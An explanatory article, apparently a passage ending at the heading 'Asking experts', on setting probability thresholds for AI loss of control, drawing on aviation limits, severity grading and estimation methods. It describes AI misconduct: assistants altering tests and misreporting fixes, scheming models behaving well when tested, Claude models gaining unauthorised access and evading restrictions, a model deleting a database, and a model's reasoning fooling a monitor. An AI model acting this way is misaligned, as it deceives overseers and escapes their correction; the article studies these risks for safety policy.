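# Probabilistic risk thresholds for AI misalignment and loss of control

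## What risk thresholds are and what loss of control means

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power have long used such thresholds. Some researchers now want them for the most advanced AI systems, particularly for loss of control, in which people can no longer steer, correct or stop a system they have built. Nobody has yet seen a severe case, and the worst would end in human extinction, so it is not obvious that anyone can set a meaningful threshold for it.

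"Risk" has more than one technical meaning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whether good or bad. Safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 define it more narrowly, as the probability of harm to people combined with its severity. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower definition for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and the European Union's AI Act also refers to probability and severity. A risk threshold depends on this narrower definition. It fixes the severity by naming a harm, then limits the probability by setting the highest level that people will accept, called the tolerance.

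### The limit in aviation

The best-known tolerance comes from US aviation. Federal rules for large aircraft require that any "catastrophic" failure condition be "extremely improbable", and that no single failure produce one. The numbers behind these words are in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The agency calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane, and it generally puts any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing in that class. "Extremely improbable" means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. Milder failures may be likelier, in steps of a hundred:

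| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

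To get the average, engineers predict how many times the failure will occur over the working life of all airplanes of that type, then divide by the total hours those airplanes will fly. If a type flies 100 million hours, engineers would expect a given catastrophic failure at the limit to occur 0.1 times, so it would most probably never happen. This matches the agency's verbal definition, a condition not expected to occur in the entire life of the fleet.

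The figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. All such failures together should therefore stay below one per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this turned out to be impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

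10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

The first of the three inputs was an estimate of how often severe accidents already happened, and the other two were rough guesses. The Federal Aviation Administration has kept the resulting number because aircraft in service have stayed acceptably safe under it.

Even so, the agency gives the number a modest role. The document is guidance without the force of law, and a manufacturer may show compliance by other means. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The agency also declines to quantify some things, such as mistakes by the crew. An earlier version of the guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), treated software separately too, on the grounds that nobody could feasibly assess how many errors remained after design and testing.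 For complex systems the agency now accepts "development assurance", which means planned checks throughout design to catch errors before they reach the aircraft. This limits the comparison with AI more than enthusiasts for the one-in-a-billion figure tend to allow. An AI model is software, and its developers train its behaviour into it rather than writing it line by line. The closest equivalent on an airplane is a component whose errors the agency has mostly controlled through the way engineers build it, without assigning a failure rate.

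### Capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly worked with a different kind of limit. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers added safeguards, and it serves as a stand-in for risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from an industry body for AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A risk threshold for the same danger might read: the probability that this model contributes to a pandemic with more than a million deaths must stay below 1 in 100 million per year. (The figures are only an illustration.)

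A developer can check the first limit by testing the model. Checking the second also requires estimates of who would ask for the instructions, whether they could carry them out, how often the safeguards would stop them and how far the disease would spread. The Forum therefore considers capability thresholds easier to measure at present than quantified risk, but warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release. Anyone who sets a capability threshold has already judged, at least roughly, that a model above it would be too dangerous without more protection. One proposal is to use risk thresholds mainly to inform the choice of capability threshold.

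The abilities relevant to loss of control are those that would help a system evade the people in charge of it. Google DeepMind, for example, has committed to assessing models for abilities that could undermine human control. But such abilities do harm only if the system uses them, which depends on what it is trying to do.

### Misalignment, scheming and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. For example, developers who want working software might reward a programming assistant whenever a program passes its tests. The assistant may learn to aim only for passed tests, and so alter the tests and leave the program broken.

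That assistant might do all this openly, and anyone who read the record of its work would notice. Scheming is the intentional and covert pursuit of a misaligned aim. A scheming assistant would alter the tests, report that it had repaired the program, and behave well whenever it expected someone to look. The possibility of scheming makes probabilities much harder to estimate, because a long run of good test results is weaker evidence about a system's behaviour elsewhere if the system can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it.

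Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause, but it does not always lead to loss of control, since a company may catch a misaligned model and retrain it. Loss of control can also have other causes. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts "pure malfunctions" as a second trigger and argues that they might still occur even if researchers solved alignment completely. Estimating how likely people are to lose control of a model therefore requires estimating how likely safeguards are to fail and how likely other causes are, as well as how likely the model is to be misaligned.

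Stix and colleagues also reviewed how others define loss of control and found no consensus. Some authors tie it to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill introduced in 2025 by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly, including a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming".

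These differences in wording matter for a threshold because a probability belongs to a defined event. Read literally, the senators' wording covers any chatbot that ignores an instruction, so the probability of loss of control in a given year is practically one. Under the Singapore wording, the event has not happened, and estimates of its probability can differ enormously. Two people who agree about every fact could therefore give very different probabilities for "loss of control" because they define it differently. Stix and colleagues address this variation by grading cases from minor deviations to strict loss of control, the most serious degree.

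Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, the system resists human control and might disable monitoring, copy itself to computers its developers do not manage, or deceive its supervisors. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight, perhaps because the system's decisions are too fast or intricate to review, or because review seems like a waste of money after months in which the system was nearly always right. People can then be unable to correct the system's errors even if it is not misaligned and does not resist.

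The active kind is more disputed. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for the upper house of the UK Parliament, reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, it will become a significant risk. Nobody knows how quickly the necessary abilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them. The passive kind is easier to imagine but hard to fit into a threshold. Unlike an airplane failure, which happens at a particular time and place, a gradual surrender of oversight may have no moment at which an observer could say that control was lost. Without an agreed moment, it is hard to define the event whose probability is being estimated. Most of the debate over numerical limits concerns the active kind, or at least a process that ends in a recognisable catastrophe.

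### Why the question is live

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the commitments, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company should set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and take input from trusted actors such as its home government. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

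The commitments are voluntary, and a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the system. It can therefore meet the commitments without stating a probability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that by March 2025 four more companies had joined and twelve had published safety policies.

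The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones, which it calls models with "systemic risk". The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter requires providers always to assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must estimate likelihood as well as severity, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add safeguards and reassess if it is not. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the provider must describe and justify.

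On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties behind the Code for general-purpose models, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues. These duties apply after something has gone wrong, so they don't require anyone to estimate the likelihood beforehand. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The department would need a method for producing the estimate and something to compare it with.

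### Three difficulties

The aviation limit had several advantages that an AI limit would lack, including a ceiling on the possible harm. A crash can kill at most everyone aboard and some people on the ground, and the class "catastrophic" begins at two deaths. The damage from loss of control depends on the AI system's powers and objectives. The House of Lords Library notes that some experts think loss of control could threaten humanity's existence if an AI gained control over weapons or financial systems. If the possible harm has no upper limit, it is unclear what severity to set a threshold for, or whether any probability above zero would be small enough.

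The British regulators had severe accidents to reason from, but no severe loss of control of AI has occurred. That tells us little about the future, because the period is short and the systems so far have been much weaker than those that cause the most concern. Stix and colleagues decline to put a probability on any of the scenarios they collect. The EU's Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. In aviation, manufacturers that lack data on a new system can build in extra margin and then learn from its performance in service. That works when the first failure is survivable and the industry can correct the design afterwards, but after an irreversible loss of control there might be nobody able to correct it.

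Finally, no one has settled what the tolerance should be. Aviation regulators could start from a level of safety that passengers already accepted, and flight-hours were a natural unit of exposure. AI has no accepted rate of catastrophe to start from, and it is unclear whether a limit should apply per model, per company or per year for the whole world. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded AI companies' published safety policies and gave every company less than 25% for defining its risk tolerances. The policies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

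## How bad the outcome could be, and whether unbounded harm defeats a threshold

Definitions of loss of control vary widely, so anyone setting a threshold has to specify which events it covers. Stix and colleagues proposed three grades in 2025, which are probably the most careful attempt so far to divide up the range. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, adopts these grades and quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls loss of control "poorly defined to date".

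### Grading loss of control

Stix and colleagues grade an event by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm involves stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set going. For example, switching off a system that has released a virus will not stop the virus.

The mildest grade is deviation, which causes limited harm and is easy to stop. In 2025 an AI coding tool from Replit wiped a production database after its user had told it not to change anything. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain. In CyberChain Reaction, a fictional scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI security system spreads through American banks, hospitals and government, flags human delay as a risk and locks out the administrators. People eventually take it offline,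 but recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. In AI 2027, a scenario forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

Stix and colleagues measured such cases in money so that they could be compared. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were specific enough for a cost estimate. Eight of these were bounded, and the four strict ones all ended in extinction. The estimates are very rough. For the CyberChain Reaction scenario, the researchers estimated what Hurricane Sandy and the much more destructive Hurricane Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States, then averaged the two results of $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion.

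| Case | Estimated cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tool deletes a database | Below $1.4 billion | Deviation |
| AI email helper makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| CyberChain Reaction | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| Engineered pandemic kills 2 to 2.8 billion people | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| AI 2027 | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

The lower border of $1.4 billion is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and choosing that figure would have put the border ten times lower. For the upper border, the researchers found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe, so they drew an illustrative line near the estimated cost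 of extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, calls the scheme "approximate rather than numerically sharp". An approximate scheme is good enough for a shared vocabulary, but a threshold needs a more precise border.

The middle grade is also extremely wide. It includes both a rise in anxiety over email and a pandemic that kills a quarter or more of humanity, because people could eventually contain either one. A threshold that covered only strict loss of control would not limit the risk of that pandemic. Because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, the scheme also cannot properly distinguish a devastating but brief disaster from a mild one that is impossible to stop. They list such cases for further research.

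The dollar value assigned to extinction is doubtful. It is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an older estimate of $600 trillion that values a life at $50,000. At that rate, $600 trillion covers 12 billion lives, about one and a half times the present population, so the estimate counts few people from future generations. The scheme also leaves out disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to determine their own future, because its effects are too uncertain to put in dollars.

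### Whether loss of control is itself the harm

Disempowerment raises the question of whether losing control is bad in itself or only because of what may follow. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe both views in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They use a safety engineering method that distinguishes losses, the real-world outcomes people want to prevent, from hazards, the system states that can lead to them. On the more common view, loss of control is a hazard. They also report Francesca Gomez's view that loss of control is a psychological harm, which people should prevent whatever its other consequences.

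Treating loss of control as equal in gravity to extinction, rather than only as a route to it, can make a threshold much stricter. Suppose the highest acceptable probability of extinction is 1 in 100 million per year, and one loss of control in a hundred would end in extinction. If loss of control matters only as a route to extinction, its probability could be as high as 1 in a million per year. If it is as grave as extinction, the limit is 1 in 100 million per year, which is a hundred times stricter.

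Anyone who thinks human control has some value of its own needs a severity scale that can rate a world in which AI systems run everything, nobody can change this, and nobody has died. A count of deaths would put the harm at zero, and a measure in dollars might even show a gain if the machines are productive. "Psychological harm" seems too narrow a name for this loss, since people who could no longer decide their own future would have lost something even if they never noticed.

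A regulator could avoid the dispute over how bad the outcome could be by setting the threshold on loss of control itself, rather than on the harm that follows. Aviation regulators do roughly this when they class a loss of safe flight as catastrophic without separately estimating how many passengers might survive. The regulator can then recognise the event before the worst has happened. The drawback is that the threshold also restricts losses of control that would have ended harmlessly.

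Public warnings about AI often cover non-lethal outcomes with a catch-all phrase. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a title taken from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad. Benthall analyses a risk as a hazard, the thing exposed to it, and how vulnerable that thing is. With extinction, the thing exposed is human life. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warns that people may find out what it is like to be a chicken, the hazard is domination, which threatens something other than human life. Estimating its likelihood would also require different evidence.

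This complaint is fair, and a threshold that used the phrase would fail because nobody could tell which outcomes it covered. But the complaint doesn't rule out a definite class of events. Barrett and colleagues count three outcomes as existential: the end of humanity, its durable disempowerment, and a collapse of civilisation too severe for recovery. A regulator could name each of these and give it a separate tolerance, though someone would still have to decide how long disempowerment must last to count as durable.

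### Limiting the average or limiting the extremes

Once the event is named, a threshold can limit its risk in two ways. An expected-harm threshold limits the average harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. An exceedance threshold limits the probability that harm reaches or exceeds a stated level. If harm has no upper limit, the choice between them can determine whether the threshold works.

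Suppose that an activity will cause H deaths, where H is at least 1 and

P(H ≥ h) = 1/h for every h ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities that are usually small but occasionally enormous. The chance of at least 10 deaths is one in ten, the chance of at least 1,000 is one in a thousand, and so on without end. The probability density is 1/h², so the expected number of deaths, integrating from 1 to infinity, is

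E[H] = ∫ h × (1/h²) dh = ∫ (1/h) dh = ∞.

Outcomes between 1 and 10 deaths add about 2.3 deaths to the average. Outcomes between 10 and 100 deaths are ten times worse but a tenth as likely, so they add another 2.3, as does each further tenfold band. The average is therefore infinite, and no expected-harm threshold, however lenient, would permit this activity.

Yet the probability of a million deaths or more is one in a million. An exceedance threshold set at a million deaths would therefore allow the activity at a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 10 million. Unbounded severity defeats an expected-harm threshold but not an exceedance threshold, which requires only the probability of reaching the chosen level of harm.

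Capping the harm at 8 billion deaths, roughly the number of people alive, reduces the average from infinity to about 24 deaths (1 + ln M for a cap of M). But the result depends on the tail, meaning how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows. With a fatter tail, P(H ≥ h) = 1/√h, the same cap gives an average of about 179,000 deaths, and a cap of 10¹⁶ gives 200 million. The cap makes the average finite, but an analyst who is unsure of the tail or the cap still knows very little about its size.

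### The dismal theorem

Real catastrophes might behave in this way, according to what the economist Martin Weitzman called the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He was writing about global warming, but he also listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other nightmare scenarios.

Suppose that growth in consumption follows a bell curve of unknown width. Analysts have to estimate the width from a limited record, and allowing for the possibility that it is greater than the record suggests gives a distribution with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes are rare but much more likely than under the bell curve. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption matters more to people the poorer they are, without limit as consumption approaches zero. As disasters get larger, their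 probability falls like a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The rise outweighs the fall in probability, so the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite, and no finite amount of data can change this.

Weitzman made the infinite answer finite by putting a floor under consumption, which he derived from the price society would put on its own survival. This price, λ, is a multiple of consumption per person. With a standard assumption about risk aversion, his model implies that people would give up a share pλ/(1 + pλ) of their consumption to avoid a life-ending catastrophe of probability p. Nobody knows the right λ for a whole civilisation, and the share depends heavily on it. If p is 0.005, the share is 83% when λ is 1,000 and a third when λ is 100, which is roughly what studies suggest for an individual life.

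William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, granted that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but maintained that the finite answer still depends on obscure details of how the analyst trims the tail of the probability distribution.

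Nordhaus (2010) gave a fuller reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. He objected first to the assumed preferences. A society that held them would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10²⁰, but real societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. He also argued that fat tails alone do not produce the infinity. In his simplified model, falls in consumption follow a Pareto distribution, and the infinity appears only if the usual measure of risk aversion is greater than one plus the distribution's exponent. (A lower exponent means a fatter tail.) From falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated an exponent of about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. Even at the lower figure, risk aversion would have to exceed about 3.4, and Weitzman had used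 2. However, Weitzman's model put the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes the infinity much easier to reach.

The objection about preferences applies equally to AI, but the evidence on tails does not. Wars and turmoil in commodity prices caused many of the worst collapses in the data, and none came from a loss of control over AI. Nordhaus could also use ancient climate records to set an upper limit on how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. He himself named "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that might turn out to be dismal.

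The part of Weitzman's argument that survives makes an expected-harm threshold unattractive for loss of control, because the average would depend mostly on how analysts treated outcomes that nobody has observed. But his argument also poses a problem for exceedance thresholds. He thought it "arbitrary and problematic" to discard disasters because their probability falls below some cutoff, and an exceedance threshold makes it easy to do something similar with any risk below the tolerance.

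### Who counts as a victim

Expected harm depends on whom one counts, even when everything is finite. Take a 1-in-100-million risk of extinction. Among 8 billion people it amounts to

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 80 expected deaths.

Benthall observes that what is at stake could include all human life until the sun burns out. Suppose, more modestly, that a billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years and that each lives for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, and the same risk amounts to

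10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million expected deaths.

Most of these are lives that would never begin, and philosophers disagree about whether that harms anyone. The AI system and its probability of causing extinction are the same in both calculations.

An expected-harm threshold of 100 deaths would permit this risk on the first count, but on the second the risk would be a million times too high. The probability would have to fall to 1 in 125 trillion to reduce the second count's expected deaths to 80, and someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad could not accept any probability above zero. An exceedance threshold for extinction compares the 1 in 100 million probability directly with the tolerance, whichever lives one counts. People who disagree about future generations can therefore measure the same probability, though they will still disagree about what the tolerance should be.

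### What an exceedance threshold leaves out

The drawback of this robustness is that an exceedance threshold treats all harms above its line the same. Suppose the line is a million deaths and the tolerance is 1 in 100 million per year. One AI model has exactly that chance of killing a million people, and another has the same chance of killing everyone. Both just meet the limit, although the expected deaths are 0.01 a year for the first and 80 for the second. If the second model's developer found a way to limit the worst case to a million deaths, the model would still only just meet the limit. The threshold also does not restrict harms below the line, so a model certain to kill 900,000 people would pass.

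Setting several thresholds would help, as aviation regulators do for four classes of failure. A regulator might set separate tolerances for a thousand deaths, a million, a billion, and extinction. The tolerated probability would have to fall faster than the number of deaths rises. If ten times as many deaths need only be ten times less likely, an activity with the Pareto distribution above could meet infinitely many thresholds and still have infinite expected harm. Requiring them to be a hundred times less likely, so that the limit is 1/h², keeps expected harm to no more than 2.

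A series that counts only people now alive stops at extinction anyway. Permanent disempowerment does not fit naturally into that series and would need a separate line. Stix and colleagues leave open how to measure disempowerment.

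## Estimating the probability of an event with no track record

To apply an exceedance threshold, someone has to estimate how likely the named event is, and the estimate depends heavily on what they mean by "probability".

The most familiar meaning is frequency: the number of times something happened, divided by the number of occasions on which it could have happened. The British regulators who counted severe accidents per million flight-hours were using a frequency. A modelled probability comes from breaking an event into parts, estimating each part and combining the results by calculation. Aircraft engineers do this when they work out how often several components would fail on the same flight. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects the event, given everything they know. Philosophers often explain it through betting: someone with a degree of belief of 10% would think £1 a fair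 price for a ticket that pays £10 if the event occurs. (Nobody could collect on human extinction, so the bet is only a way of explaining the idea.)

A threshold for strict loss of control cannot use frequency alone, because no such event has happened yet. It could use either a modelled probability, which combines measured frequencies for some parts of the model with degrees of belief for the rest, or a direct degree of belief that the event will happen.

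### How much testing a small probability needs

A record without failures is still evidence. Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

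After 300 trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 300, or 1 in 100. They call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100 million per year, a developer would need about 300 million system-years without a failure.

An AI model can run as many copies at once, which would shorten the time needed to 300 years with a million copies, or one year with 300 million. AI systems also do not satisfy the rule's assumptions, which is a more serious problem.

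Copies of a model share the same flaws. If a flaw appears only in circumstances that have not yet arisen, no copy will have shown it, and a great many may fail at once when those circumstances arise. A year of running 300 million copies without a failure might therefore provide little more evidence of safety than a year of running one.

The failure rate also changes as developers replace their models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic then built a simulated test that recreated parts of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80%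 of runs, and two newer models were willing to in about 30%. The rate fell in this case, but it could as easily rise sharply from one model to the next, and a clean record for the older model would give no warning of the increase.

Scheming breaks the rule more completely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is a schemer that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is such a schemer after a clean record is

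0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99q),

where q is the probability that an ordinary model would have produced the same record. Since q cannot be greater than 1, the answer cannot fall below 1%, however many tests the model passes. Real models presumably recognise tests less reliably than this, so testing does provide some evidence about them, but much less than the rule of three implies.

Models already reason about whether they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulated test, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Their belief that the situation was not real was associated with worse behaviour, whereas a schemer would behave better if it believed it was being tested, so a failure rate measured in tests could be too high or too low. Developers cannot simply read a model's written reasoning to find out what it believes, because Anthropic's tests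 for the Mythos 5 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) showed that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

### Extrapolating from small incidents

Deviation, the mildest grade of loss of control, now happens often enough to measure. In Anthropic's monitoring, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card.

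Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour than the four security incidents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company nonetheless cut web access in all its internal tests, and that the form was an invented tip to the police.

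Turning incidents into a frequency also requires counting the occasions on which they could have happened, and the choice of occasions can enormously change the rate calculated for much the same tendency. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts, or records of a model's work, so the four security incidents give a rate of about 1 in 120 million. That is low enough to meet a tolerance of 1 in 100 million per transcript, but most of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to attack a real system. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access, and it found three of the incidents, a rate of 1 in 47,000. In the simulated test, which put the model directly into a similar situation, the rate for Mythos 5 was 80%.

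Even with an agreed rate for small incidents, someone has to extend it to large ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that small losses, which people can observe, might well tell us something about larger risks. Seismologists do something like this for earthquakes, because the frequency of earthquakes falls with their size in a fairly regular way. Suppose that AI incidents costing at least $5 million happen ten times a year, and that their frequency falls as a power of their cost:

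N(h) = 10 × (h / $5 million)⁻ᵃ per year,

where N(h) is the yearly number of incidents that cost at least h. A strict loss of control might cost $500 trillion, which is 100 million times as much as the smallest incident in the count. The predicted frequency then depends almost entirely on the exponent a:

| Exponent a | Predicted frequency of a $500 trillion loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 per year |
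| 1 | 1 in 10 million per year |
| 1.5 | 1 in 100 billion per year |

A hundred recorded incidents would narrow an exponent near 1 only to a range of about 0.8 to 1.2. The predicted risk would then range from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 400 million per year, so the same data would be consistent with a risk far above or well below a tolerance of 1 in 100 million.

There is also little reason to expect incidents of different severity to follow one regular curve. Earthquakes of all sizes come from the same process, but Anthropic found that each of its incidents involved a single copy of Claude pursuing its assigned task, with no coordination between copies, no aims beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. An active and strict loss of control would probably involve at least some of these. A developer could eliminate careless behaviour without changing the risk of deliberate resistance, or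 reduce the number of recorded incidents by training a model to hide them.

The incidents are more informative about how well people detect misalignment. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and its first scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Facts like these could inform a model that estimates each part of the risk separately.

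### Estimates built from parts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he multiplied the probabilities of several conditions for an existential catastrophe, such as AI systems being able to pursue goals on their own, and arrived at more than 10%. Reviewers who used the same model reached different estimates.

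Estimates made by multiplying factors were unlikely to agree, because small differences in each factor compound. With six factors, the product is 1.6% if each is 50%, 12% if each is 70%, and 53% if each is 90%. The method makes disagreement easier to examine, since two people can find the factor on which they differ most. But if nobody can measure the factors, the product is still a degree of belief.

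Multiplication also requires each factor to take the others into account. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss one in a million. If they miss the same attacks, both will miss one in 1,000. The security incidents provide an example of safeguards that could fail together. Mythos 5 had persuaded itself that its surroundings were simulated, and when Anthropic later tried out a new monitor on the record, the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too. (Other monitors would have caught it.)

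Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to replace some of the guesswork with measurement in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They call the probability that a superintelligent AI will escape human control the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

Their method starts with contests between two AI models, one acting as overseer and the other trying to defeat it. From the results, the researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer should win with probability

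1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent should win 50% of the time, and one 400 points behind should win about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by a public chatbot leaderboard, and fitted lines showing how skill in each role grows with ability. The lines let them predict contests between models further apart in ability.

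They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each link. For each game they chose the number of links that made this product largest. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the predicted success rates were:

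| Game | Success rate of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate, with a weaker model as judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden faults in computer code | 10.0% |
| A role-played attempt to escape from a company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. The figure for debate is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

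Subtracting each rate from 100% gives failure rates of 48% to 91%, but these are not estimates of the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues think their method could produce such an estimate if researchers applied it to more realistic settings. They instructed models to act deceptively, and a model with misaligned aims may behave differently. They measured single contests and assumed that the links in a chain would succeed or fail independently and that the fitted lines would continue without levelling off. The models they tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and are now far behind the best.

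More realistic games would still not measure the probability of loss of control. In every game, one side is trying to defeat oversight, so the result is the probability that oversight fails if a system tries to defeat it. To get the probability of loss of control, one has to multiply this by the probability that a system will try, then add the probability of losing control without any such attempt, for example because people gradually give up oversight. The games do not measure either of these additional probabilities.

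Engels and colleagues also point out that a society might face the same risk repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brings a probability p of permanent loss of control, people keep control through k generations with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. That probability falls below half after seven generations if p is 10%, and after about 69 million if p is 1 in 100 million.

### Asking experts

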